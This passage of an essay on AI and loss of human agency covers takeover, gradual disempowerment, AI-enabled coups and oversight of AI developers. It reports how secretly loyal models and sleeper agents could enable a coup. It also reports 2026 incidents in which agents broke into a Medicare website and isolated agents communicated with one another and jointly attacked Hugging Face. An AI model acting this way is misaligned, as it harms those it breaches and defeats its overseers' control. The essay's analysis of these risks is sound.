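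Agency differs from survival and welfare, since a small child with loving parents may be safe and happy but decides very little. It also differs from consent. If everyone in a nation freely voted to make the president ruler for life, they would all have consented, but a year later none of them could act on a change of mind. Voters who lose an ordinary election have not consented to the winner's policies, but they keep their agency because they can win the next one.

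People can have agency without controlling every machine. Airline passengers choose where to go even though they don't fly the plane. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

### A benevolent caretaker

In a hypothetical world, an AI system called the Caretaker is in charge. It is kind, never misjudges what people will enjoy, and gives everyone 200 healthy and pleasant years. Everyone voted for it at the start. People still make choices, but their choices change nothing important. A woman trains as a doctor, but the Caretaker has already cured the people she would have treated. A couple argue about moving abroad, but the Caretaker makes sure their lives turn out the same either way. Parliament meets, but the Caretaker carries out only its decisions about flags and festivals.

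These people have survival, welfare and consent, but by the definition above they have almost no agency. A small adjustment would restore much of it, because agency depends on what people are able to change. If a majority could dismiss the Caretaker at a month's notice, and people had kept the skills to run things themselves, they would have collective agency even if they never used this power and daily life stayed the same.

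People have to be able to dismiss the Caretaker in practice, though. If nobody remembered how to run a hospital or a power station, dismissing it would be disastrous. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation can have legal authority over an AI system, and physical access to it, but find it hard to switch off because nothing else can do the work. Independent fallback systems, rehearsed handovers and staff who keep the old skills would make switching off less disruptive.

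Voters who dislike a government can remove it together, whereas the Caretaker's subjects could not remove the Caretaker even if they all agreed. A sceptic might say that ordinary voters already live much like those subjects, since one vote among 100 million hardly ever decides an election, but that comparison considers only what each voter can do alone.

Someone who values agency for its own sake would say the Caretaker's world lacks something good, even though nobody suffers. The doctor wanted to heal people and has healed no one, and the Caretaker treats adults as children, however kindly. How bad this is depends on how much agency matters compared with other goods. A person could value self-government highly and still accept the Caretaker if it ended war and cancer.

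Others value agency only as a means to good results. People usually know their own interests better than a ruler does, and a ruler whom nobody can remove may stop caring about them. On this view the Caretaker's subjects have lost nothing, because in the story it is guaranteed to be kind and never make mistakes. A real government would have no such guarantee. Suppose a world run by a good AI system is worth 100, one run by people is worth 80, and one run permanently by an AI system with subtly bad values is worth 10. If the chance of bad values is 5%, an irreversible handover is worth 95.5 in expectation, which is better than 80. But a handover that people could reverse is worth 99, because they would go back to governing themselves if the system turned out to be bad. Being able to reverse the decision is therefore worth 3.5, even to someone who cares only about results.

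This assumes that people would use the power well, but they might dismiss a good system because of a rumour. On these figures, the irreversible handover has the higher expected value if the chance of that is above about 18%. Someone who values agency only as a means therefore has to judge how likely people are to make such a mistake. Anyone who values agency for itself has a further reason to keep the power, and would refuse even a perfect caretaker if self-government added more than 20 to the value of a world run by people.

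### Takeover by AI systems

The most familiar way to lose agency is for AI systems to seize control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this fear to two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. The second, discussed earlier, is that power helps with almost any goal. In an example credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, an AI system told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. In such scenarios, every computer the system gains helps it gain more, and nothing limits its growth.

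A takeover could end human agency without killing anyone. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways it could disempower people. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get desirable things (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). The Caretaker, for example, completely disenfranchises its subjects while giving them nearly everything they want.

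The main objection, from Thorstad, is that power can be useful to an AI system without the system pursuing it far enough to disempower humanity. This applies to a bloodless takeover too, because the system would still have to defeat every attempt to remove it. The objection gives reason to think a takeover is less likely, but it doesn't apply to the other two ways of losing agency, which don't require any AI system to seek power.

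### Gradual displacement

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence once economies, states and cultures no longer need them, even if each AI system does what its users ask. These institutions mostly give people what they want today, but nothing guarantees this. Markets reliably supply coffee, but they have also supplied many things that most people now find repugnant.

People now keep economies, states and cultures responsive in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and unintentionally, because these systems depend on them. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because employers need their work. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence may matter more than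 the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

| System | What it needs from people now | How this protects them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Firms have to pay workers and make things they want to buy | AI systems do the work, so most people lose their wages |
| State | Taxes, officials and soldiers | Rulers need people to be productive and willing to cooperate | Taxes on AI profits fund the state, and AI systems staff its offices and army |
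| Culture | People who create, believe and repeat ideas | Ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear along with it | AI systems create ideas and spread them to one another |

If the systems depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike does little harm to a firm that can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while depending less on everyone else. Even dictators have needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated army would remove that limit. People might also create more culture than ever while losing influence over its direction. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

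AI systems may also follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Media companies already profit from content that is hard to stop watching. AI systems could test far more such content and tailor it to each viewer.

Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to influence both laws and public attitudes. Even a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend for money on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

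In the last step, these changes reinforce one another until people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and by then they have lost the means to recover. This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that replaces its staff, or a government that automates its offices, may be acting sensibly given what its rivals are doing. The competitive pressure could start before AI systems can work alone, since *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will first compete with other people who use AI assistants.

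Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes the problem worse, although societies notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. For example, the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and China's Communist Party can tightly control how companies deploy AI. He therefore thinks a permanent worldwide loss of influence is less likely than a variety of outcomes.

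This is a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, and displacement would remove that need, so resistance is likely to work best early on. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects serious social conflict, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect a quiet decline. Different national paths help only if countries that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people have the least influence.

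The comparison with oil states has a weakness too. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives. However, Norway needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state hardly needed them.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take control of a state. Leaders have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and AI could reduce how many they need.

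Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would then do the same to their successors, until secretly loyal systems controlled weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. A few people might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons or hack into military robots. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have carried out successful ones.

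The more people a coup needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people to cooperate, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to about 90%. Real soldiers influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, so the true difference would be smaller.

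After the coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. A dictatorship in one country is not an existential catastrophe, because the rest of the world could outlast it. But Forethought warns that the country leading in AI might become so dominant that whoever seized power there could go on to control the world.

The main objection is that many things would have to go wrong at once. Forethought accepts that AI would have to become far more capable than it was in April 2025. Loyal AI systems would be a danger only if governments and armies deployed them, and there would probably be pressure to make those systems obey the law. Rival companies with similar models might also detect a plot or help resist it, though Forethought thinks the risk would be serious even with several leading companies.

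The need for more capable AI is less reassuring than it was then, because AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. The need for deployment is a better safeguard, since a government can refuse to give machines sole control of its weapons. Even so, a group with exclusive access to the best systems might build its own weapons. Forethought believes countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them begins now.

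### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk decisive if the catastrophe would be abrupt, like a takeover by a superintelligent system. She contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up and weaken institutions until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made it hard to know what to believe, governments watch everyone, and hackers can break into household devices. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The world could have survived any one of these problems alone.

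*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts gradual and accumulative loss of control in one category, but they can end very differently. In the milder futures Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence over their institutions, though these may work smoothly, with less crime and faster growth. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the institutions break down. Backup power supplies would help prevent that collapse but would do little for people the economy no longer needed.

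Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a local problem can spread everywhere, but humanity recovered from it, so it is not evidence that a worldwide collapse would be permanent.

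### What this does to the ranking

If a permanent loss of agency can be an existential catastrophe, some goals that seemed to compete with preventing existential risk become ways of preventing it. Limits on surveillance, for example, help people organise against a would-be dictator. Competition law may stop one company from getting exclusive access to the most capable AI. Defences against cyberattacks and disinformation would also count, under Kasirzadeh's argument, if those harms could contribute to an irreversible collapse.

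*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) goes further and makes democratic integrity the main objective of AI governance. Its seven risks include discrimination, surveillance, concentrated power and the loss of civic participation and human agency. People must be alive to govern themselves, so anyone who puts self-government first also has a strong reason to prevent extinction. Someone who puts survival first has no such reason to protect self-government and could accept the Caretaker. Including agency in the first goal therefore rules out some ways of preventing extinction that a goal of survival alone would allow.

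Extinction and permanent human disempowerment are both called existential catastrophes, but they may not be equally bad. Suppose a government can either cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or cut the risk of permanent but comfortable disempowerment by 0.5 points. The second choice is better only if disempowerment would destroy more than a fifth of the future's value. Someone who trusts the AI in charge and values agency only as a means may think the loss is smaller than that, while someone who values self-government for itself may think it is much larger.

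Critics can object that this stretches the term "existential" too far. If fraud, bias and job losses all count because they might contribute to a collapse, then nearly every problem gets priority, and priority means little. Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, avoids this by defining a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Bostrom's definition was wider from the start. His 2002 list included slow declines that he called "whimpers", such as one in which evolution erodes humanity's core values. The idea of a gradual existential catastrophe is therefore not new, though it may still be too broad to guide a budget.

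A better answer to the critics is that a harm should count only in proportion to its effect on the risk. If there were a 1% chance of a collapse that ends in extinction, and 1,000 harms contributed to it equally, ending one of them would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, the same as policy A. Policy B would then still be better if we count only people alive today. A single harm, such as biased hiring software in one country, probably contributes much less. If the collapse happens only after enough harms have built up, ending one might make no difference.

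Nobody can yet measure these contributions. Kasirzadeh counts only "critically significant" social risks but doesn't say where the threshold lies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect gradual disempowerment until after they had given up their authority. It adds that the concept still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of new laws, but they have not said what level of any of these would be dangerous.

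Until such thresholds exist, a reasonable test is whether the loss of agency would affect most of the world, whether people would be unable to reverse it, and whether someone can explain how a given policy would make it less likely. Forethought's proposal that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup passes this test, at least in a country powerful enough to dominate the others. Action against the deepfake in Ireland's presidential election fails it because voters could learn the truth and choose differently next time. Measures against job losses are harder to classify. Governments can still reverse the job losses so far, but if the losses continued for long enough, workers might lose the bargaining power they would need to demand a reversal.

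The objection therefore holds for most present harms, but not for a coup that could spread worldwide. Victims of harms that fail the test can still have strong claims of justice.

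## Oversight, accountability and legitimate limits on AI developers

A handful of companies decide how capable the most advanced AI systems become, how thoroughly to test them and when to release them. Most people whom a bad decision could harm have no say in it. If outsiders could inspect these companies, demand explanations and set limits, a catastrophe might become less likely and the public would keep some control over the technology. People who put survival first could then support the same rules as people who put self-government first. But a check on developers can serve one of these aims without the other, and some serve neither.

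### What the terms mean

Oversight means that someone other than the decision-maker can see what the decision-maker does and intervene. Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. A limit is legitimate if a body entitled to impose it does so through a fair procedure and states its reasons, and if people can challenge it.

Oversight, accountability and legitimate limits can each exist without the others. If an outside engineer working at an AI company sees every test result and can halt a training run, but nobody can make the directors answer for what they do, the company is under oversight but not accountable. A court that can fine the company after an accident, but cannot see its tests or stop a launch, provides accountability without oversight. A parliament might ban a dangerous kind of training after a fair debate but appoint no inspectors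 and set no penalty, which would make the ban a legitimate limit without oversight or accountability. An employee who secretly sabotages a training run because he fears the model also imposes a limit, perhaps a wise one, but it is not legitimate because nobody authorized it and nobody can appeal it.

Overseeing AI developers requires both information about their systems and the power to act on it, but real arrangements often provide only one. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The review is voluntary, and officials have no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*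 (2026). That same month, Australia had the power to act because its law already prohibited computer intrusions, but it did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website.

### How each check could help and where it can fail

An outside evaluator may catch faults that a company misses or has a reason to overlook. If the company's own tests catch 80% of dangerous faults and outside tests catch half of the rest, the share missed falls from 20% to 10%. But outside evaluators may find nothing new if they repeat the company's tests on data the company gives them. And if the company can launch regardless of the findings, outside testing may not reduce the risk at all.

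Oversight can also give citizens the facts they need to judge whether they want a technology, if the overseers publish what they find. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. It had still not released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secret testing may make a model safer, but it informs officials without informing voters.

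The overseer needs staff and money as well. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By contrast, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day that autumn just to search its own records for agents that had misbehaved, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Spending at that rate would use up CAISSI's annual budget in less than 20 days.

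Accountability works by making carelessness cost companies more than they gain from it. Suppose a company would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test and launching early. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected penalty is only $100,000. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh the gain. Better inspection would allow a smaller fine, and if detection were certain, just over $100 million would be enough.

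Nobody would be left to impose penalties after human extinction, so accountability can reduce existential risk only if it applies to earlier failures, such as skipped tests, concealed incidents and small accidents. Even then, it will help only if small failures give warning of the large one, and they may not.

Who a company answers to also matters. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive for being too cautious. This is strict accountability, but it does not keep decisions in public hands. Public control requires the company to answer to courts, regulators or elected representatives.

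Unlike inspection, a limit that binds every developer can also ease the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes, because no developer loses ground to its rivals by complying. If lawmakers set the limit, voters can replace them and have it changed. But a legitimate limit may still be unsafe, since an elected government would be within its rights to race ahead or to set the limit in the wrong place. Someone who cared only about survival might then prefer an illegitimate limit that worked, while someone who valued self-government for itself would have a strong reason to reject it.

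### Who is exposed and who is responsible

The panel of experts that rated 24 AI risks for Saeri and colleagues also judged who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for addressing it, on scales from one to five. AI users and the public had median vulnerability scores of four or five on nearly every risk. The affected public scored only two or three for responsibility, while developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored four or five on nearly every risk. Developers' own vulnerability was usually three or four, mostly because of lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage.

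Saeri and colleagues describe a moral hazard in AI development. A developer that holds back a dangerous capability loses sales, while the benefit goes to society at large, so the developer has too little reason to be careful. Aviation has a similar problem, because passengers die in crashes that engineers and manufacturers are the ones able to prevent. Mandatory standards, enforcement and liability compensate for this in aviation, but Saeri and colleagues find that comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing.

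The ratings are opinions, and they don't show that any particular rule would work. They are also partly moral judgements, because the panel's definition of responsibility combined an obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm. The argument from moral hazard can be made without a panel. When criminals clone a voice to rob a pensioner, the pensioner loses money, usually at no expense to the model's developer.

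The argument is a little weaker for extinction, because the developers would die too. But an executive who risks everyone's life for a fortune stands to lose only his own, and the other 8 billion people have no say in the decision. Governments have imperfect incentives too, because they want growth, tax revenue and military strength from the same companies they are supposed to restrain.

### Who knew about the incidents of 2026

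The breach in Australia shows how long information can take to reach people who could act on it. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test when it broke into a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. A minister released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach on 23 November, after a senator asked for them. The table is based on the account in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and uses Australian time.

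| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website, apparently without anyone noticing |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
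| 17 September | Advisers to the minister responsible |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Late September | The public |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had no record of the breach for about 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 before telling the Australians, and the message took another nine to pass through the government. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery, like the one in Utah's failed bill, would have brought the warning forward by about two weeks. Only better monitoring of OpenAI's own agents could have shortened the first 54 days. A law that covered only catastrophic incidents might not have applied, since officials rated the impact as low and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

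Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The company said it had spent the time validating and investigating the facts. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email, so the government was relying on the company to report itself, even though it had police, courts and a cyber intelligence agency.

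Officials were also reluctant to publicize the breach. On 18 September the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about it without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, since the investigation was still going on, but by then the website had been offline for three days and the public had heard nothing. Parliament later got the government's internal messages, whereas OpenAI gave it testimony. The company's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

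A legal duty to report wouldn't guarantee prompt reporting. Services Australia already has to notify Australia's privacy regulator of serious data breaches, but auditors found that in 117 of 165 cases it took at least 50 days to do so after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. That is slower than OpenAI's 29 days. A reporting law needs a deadline, someone who checks whether companies meet it, and a recipient who reads the reports.

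Hugging Face was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI found this out only on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

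METR's investigation gave the public an account that did not come only from the company. But it appeared six weeks after the attack, and a non-profit can't compel a company to hand over evidence or penalise it for what the evidence shows. Hugging Face's disclosure probably did more good. It led OpenAI to review its earlier training and testing, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, which many of them might otherwise still not know about.

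Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Companies sometimes publish embarrassing facts voluntarily, but outsiders cannot tell how much remains undiscovered or unpublished. When Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no such cases in Australia, the committee had little means of checking.

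These incidents all happened while companies were training or testing their models. A government review shortly before release, as requested in the American order of June, would have come too late to prevent them. Some outside checks have to begin while a model is still in development.

### What became of voluntary promises

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). No company has a significant lead in a close race, so Anthropic would be least likely to pause when developers were most rushed.

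A reasonable argument for the change is that if the more careful company stops and the others continue, the most powerful systems will come from less careful companies. But this is also a reason not to rely on such promises, because a company can withdraw them as soon as keeping them puts it at a disadvantage. A law that also bound Anthropic's competitors would have removed much of the reason to back out.

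In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered instead to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could notice problems during training, months before they could in a review at release. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) traces the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who visit nuclear sites.

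Those inspectors work for an international agency under treaties. An evaluator invited by an AI company can see a great deal, but the company may be able to choose someone friendly, restrict what the evaluator publishes or end the arrangement. The offers would be more useful if evaluators could report directly to a regulator and the company could not dismiss them for it. The companies' own safety staff don't always feel free to speak. In October three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were hindering safety work, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. This is only their side of the dispute, but it shows why an evaluator's job should not depend on the company under evaluation.

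### Binding laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. The reasoning behind it, as described in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), is that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that government bodies can verify and later lawmakers can use.

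This is a sensible way to learn, though it constrains developers only loosely. Anthropic rewrote its policy the month after SB 53 took effect, and the law lets a company change its plan as long as it publishes the new version with a justification. Verification is also still weak. Ziosi says that California needs a stronger evaluation system and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

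Other states have built on the same model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The European Union goes further. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

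The White House accord contains no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". He and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

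| Measure | Who sets the rules | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's parliament and member governments | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, although each company writes its own safety plan | State officials, who receive incident reports and can read the published plans | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
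| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature, on a similar model | A new state office | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| White House accord | The companies and the president | Internal teams and auditors whom the companies hire | No legal penalty |

The differences in penalties are large enough to affect what a company does. For a developer with $50 billion in annual sales, 3% is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, where skipping a test gains $100 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the risk of a fine that size would outweigh the gain, but the risk of California's penalty would not. The European figure is a maximum, though, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, so the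 law may not cover some of the activity that caused the incidents of 2026.

The accord follows similar pledges that President Biden obtained in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those, told Sanger that officials knew even then that voluntary pledges would not be enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the new accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company can therefore choose both its auditor and its tests. The results go to its own board, which provides some accountability, but to people whose main duty is to the company.

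Voluntary agreements can still have some effect. At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatory companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Journalists and members of Congress can now ask whether the companies met these deadlines. The accord also leaves room for stronger measures, saying it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

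The government may have more influence than the documents suggest. One bill now before Congress would require official approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If companies feel unable to refuse a voluntary review, the government can limit them in practice without a statute, published criteria or a right of appeal. That might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but it would not be a legitimate limit in the sense defined above, because outsiders could not tell whether officials had held a model back for safety or for some other reason.

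Three bills would write federal limits on AI developers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

- Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
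- The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used them even internally. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, and would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering what went wrong in 2026, since it applies to models not yet on sale and gives victims someone to sue. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills, but say its biggest problem is that most of its measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months.

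Public demand for limits seems strong. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Sanger notes that AI companies need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models it helps to create. Citizens may be using their controls over land, electricity and water because they have so few over the models. It is uncertain what will become law while a Republican holds the White House.

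### Cost, speed, competition and capture

Outside checks cost money and can delay useful products. Founders and investors at an event in San Francisco in October praised the government's hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits at companies building AI for defence and security. Bostrom raises the more serious worry that people would die while waiting for better medicine. If a 30-day review delayed a superintelligence that would prevent every death, the review would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points to save as many of the people alive today as would die during the delay.

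Almost no model would be worth that much, and auditors who work alongside the developers don't have to delay a release. The cost of delay is therefore a reason to keep licensing procedures short, but barely a reason to oppose incident reports or audits. The money is an even smaller problem for companies that can spend half a million dollars a day searching their own records.

Regulators move more slowly than AI technology. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told KSL that companies now bring out new generations of models within weeks. A rule about a specific training method might be out of date before it took effect. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Some duties stay relevant for longer because they don't depend on a developer's methods,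 such as keeping records of what its agents do, telling victims promptly and letting an outsider examine the records. Even with models changing this quickly, Robinson said that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law".

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. Trump argues that the United States has to beat China. Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), calls voluntary steps by companies welcome but insufficient, and adds that China has little interest in any framework that would constrain its own development. If American rules slowed only American companies, the lead might pass to developers that American regulators couldn't inspect.

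The more a rule slows developers down, the more this matters. A company loses hardly any ground to a Chinese rival by reporting a break-in within 15 days, but it might lose its lead if it had to stop training for a year. The EU also applies its rules to any company that sells models there, wherever it is based, so a large market can impose some limits on foreign developers without a treaty. It has much less influence over models that never leave their own country, or that an army builds for itself. Only an agreement between governments would limit those, and according to Bremmer, one is not close.

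Large companies may also turn the rules to their own advantage. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, reports that LeCun considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because AI will mediate all our information. Exempting small developers, as the bills described earlier mostly do, does not protect against a regulator that has come to share the large companies' views.

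That can happen without corruption, because there are few experts and the companies want to hire them. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the California Office of Emergency Services. There is no sign that this affected what they wrote. Still, an official who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, but a regulator that never hired from industry would understand less of what it inspects.

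Politicians can capture an overseer too. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, in which case the centre would be better funded but the public would have less reason to trust its findings.

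Auditors hired by AI developers have a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and many bonds with top ratings later failed. A government could avoid the same problem by letting the regulator choose each auditor, paying for the audits with a levy on developers, and publishing the results. If an administration then pressured the regulator, state officials and independent researchers could still compare the published findings with what they had seen themselves.

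## Safety measures that could reduce human agency

Requirements for audits and incident reports restrict only a few companies. Other proposals for preventing catastrophe go much further and would let governments monitor people, take over the most advanced AI projects, use emergency powers or keep the research secret. Each of these measures might make a catastrophe less likely, but could also take decisions away from the people it is supposed to protect.

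### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom gives the best-known argument for such measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

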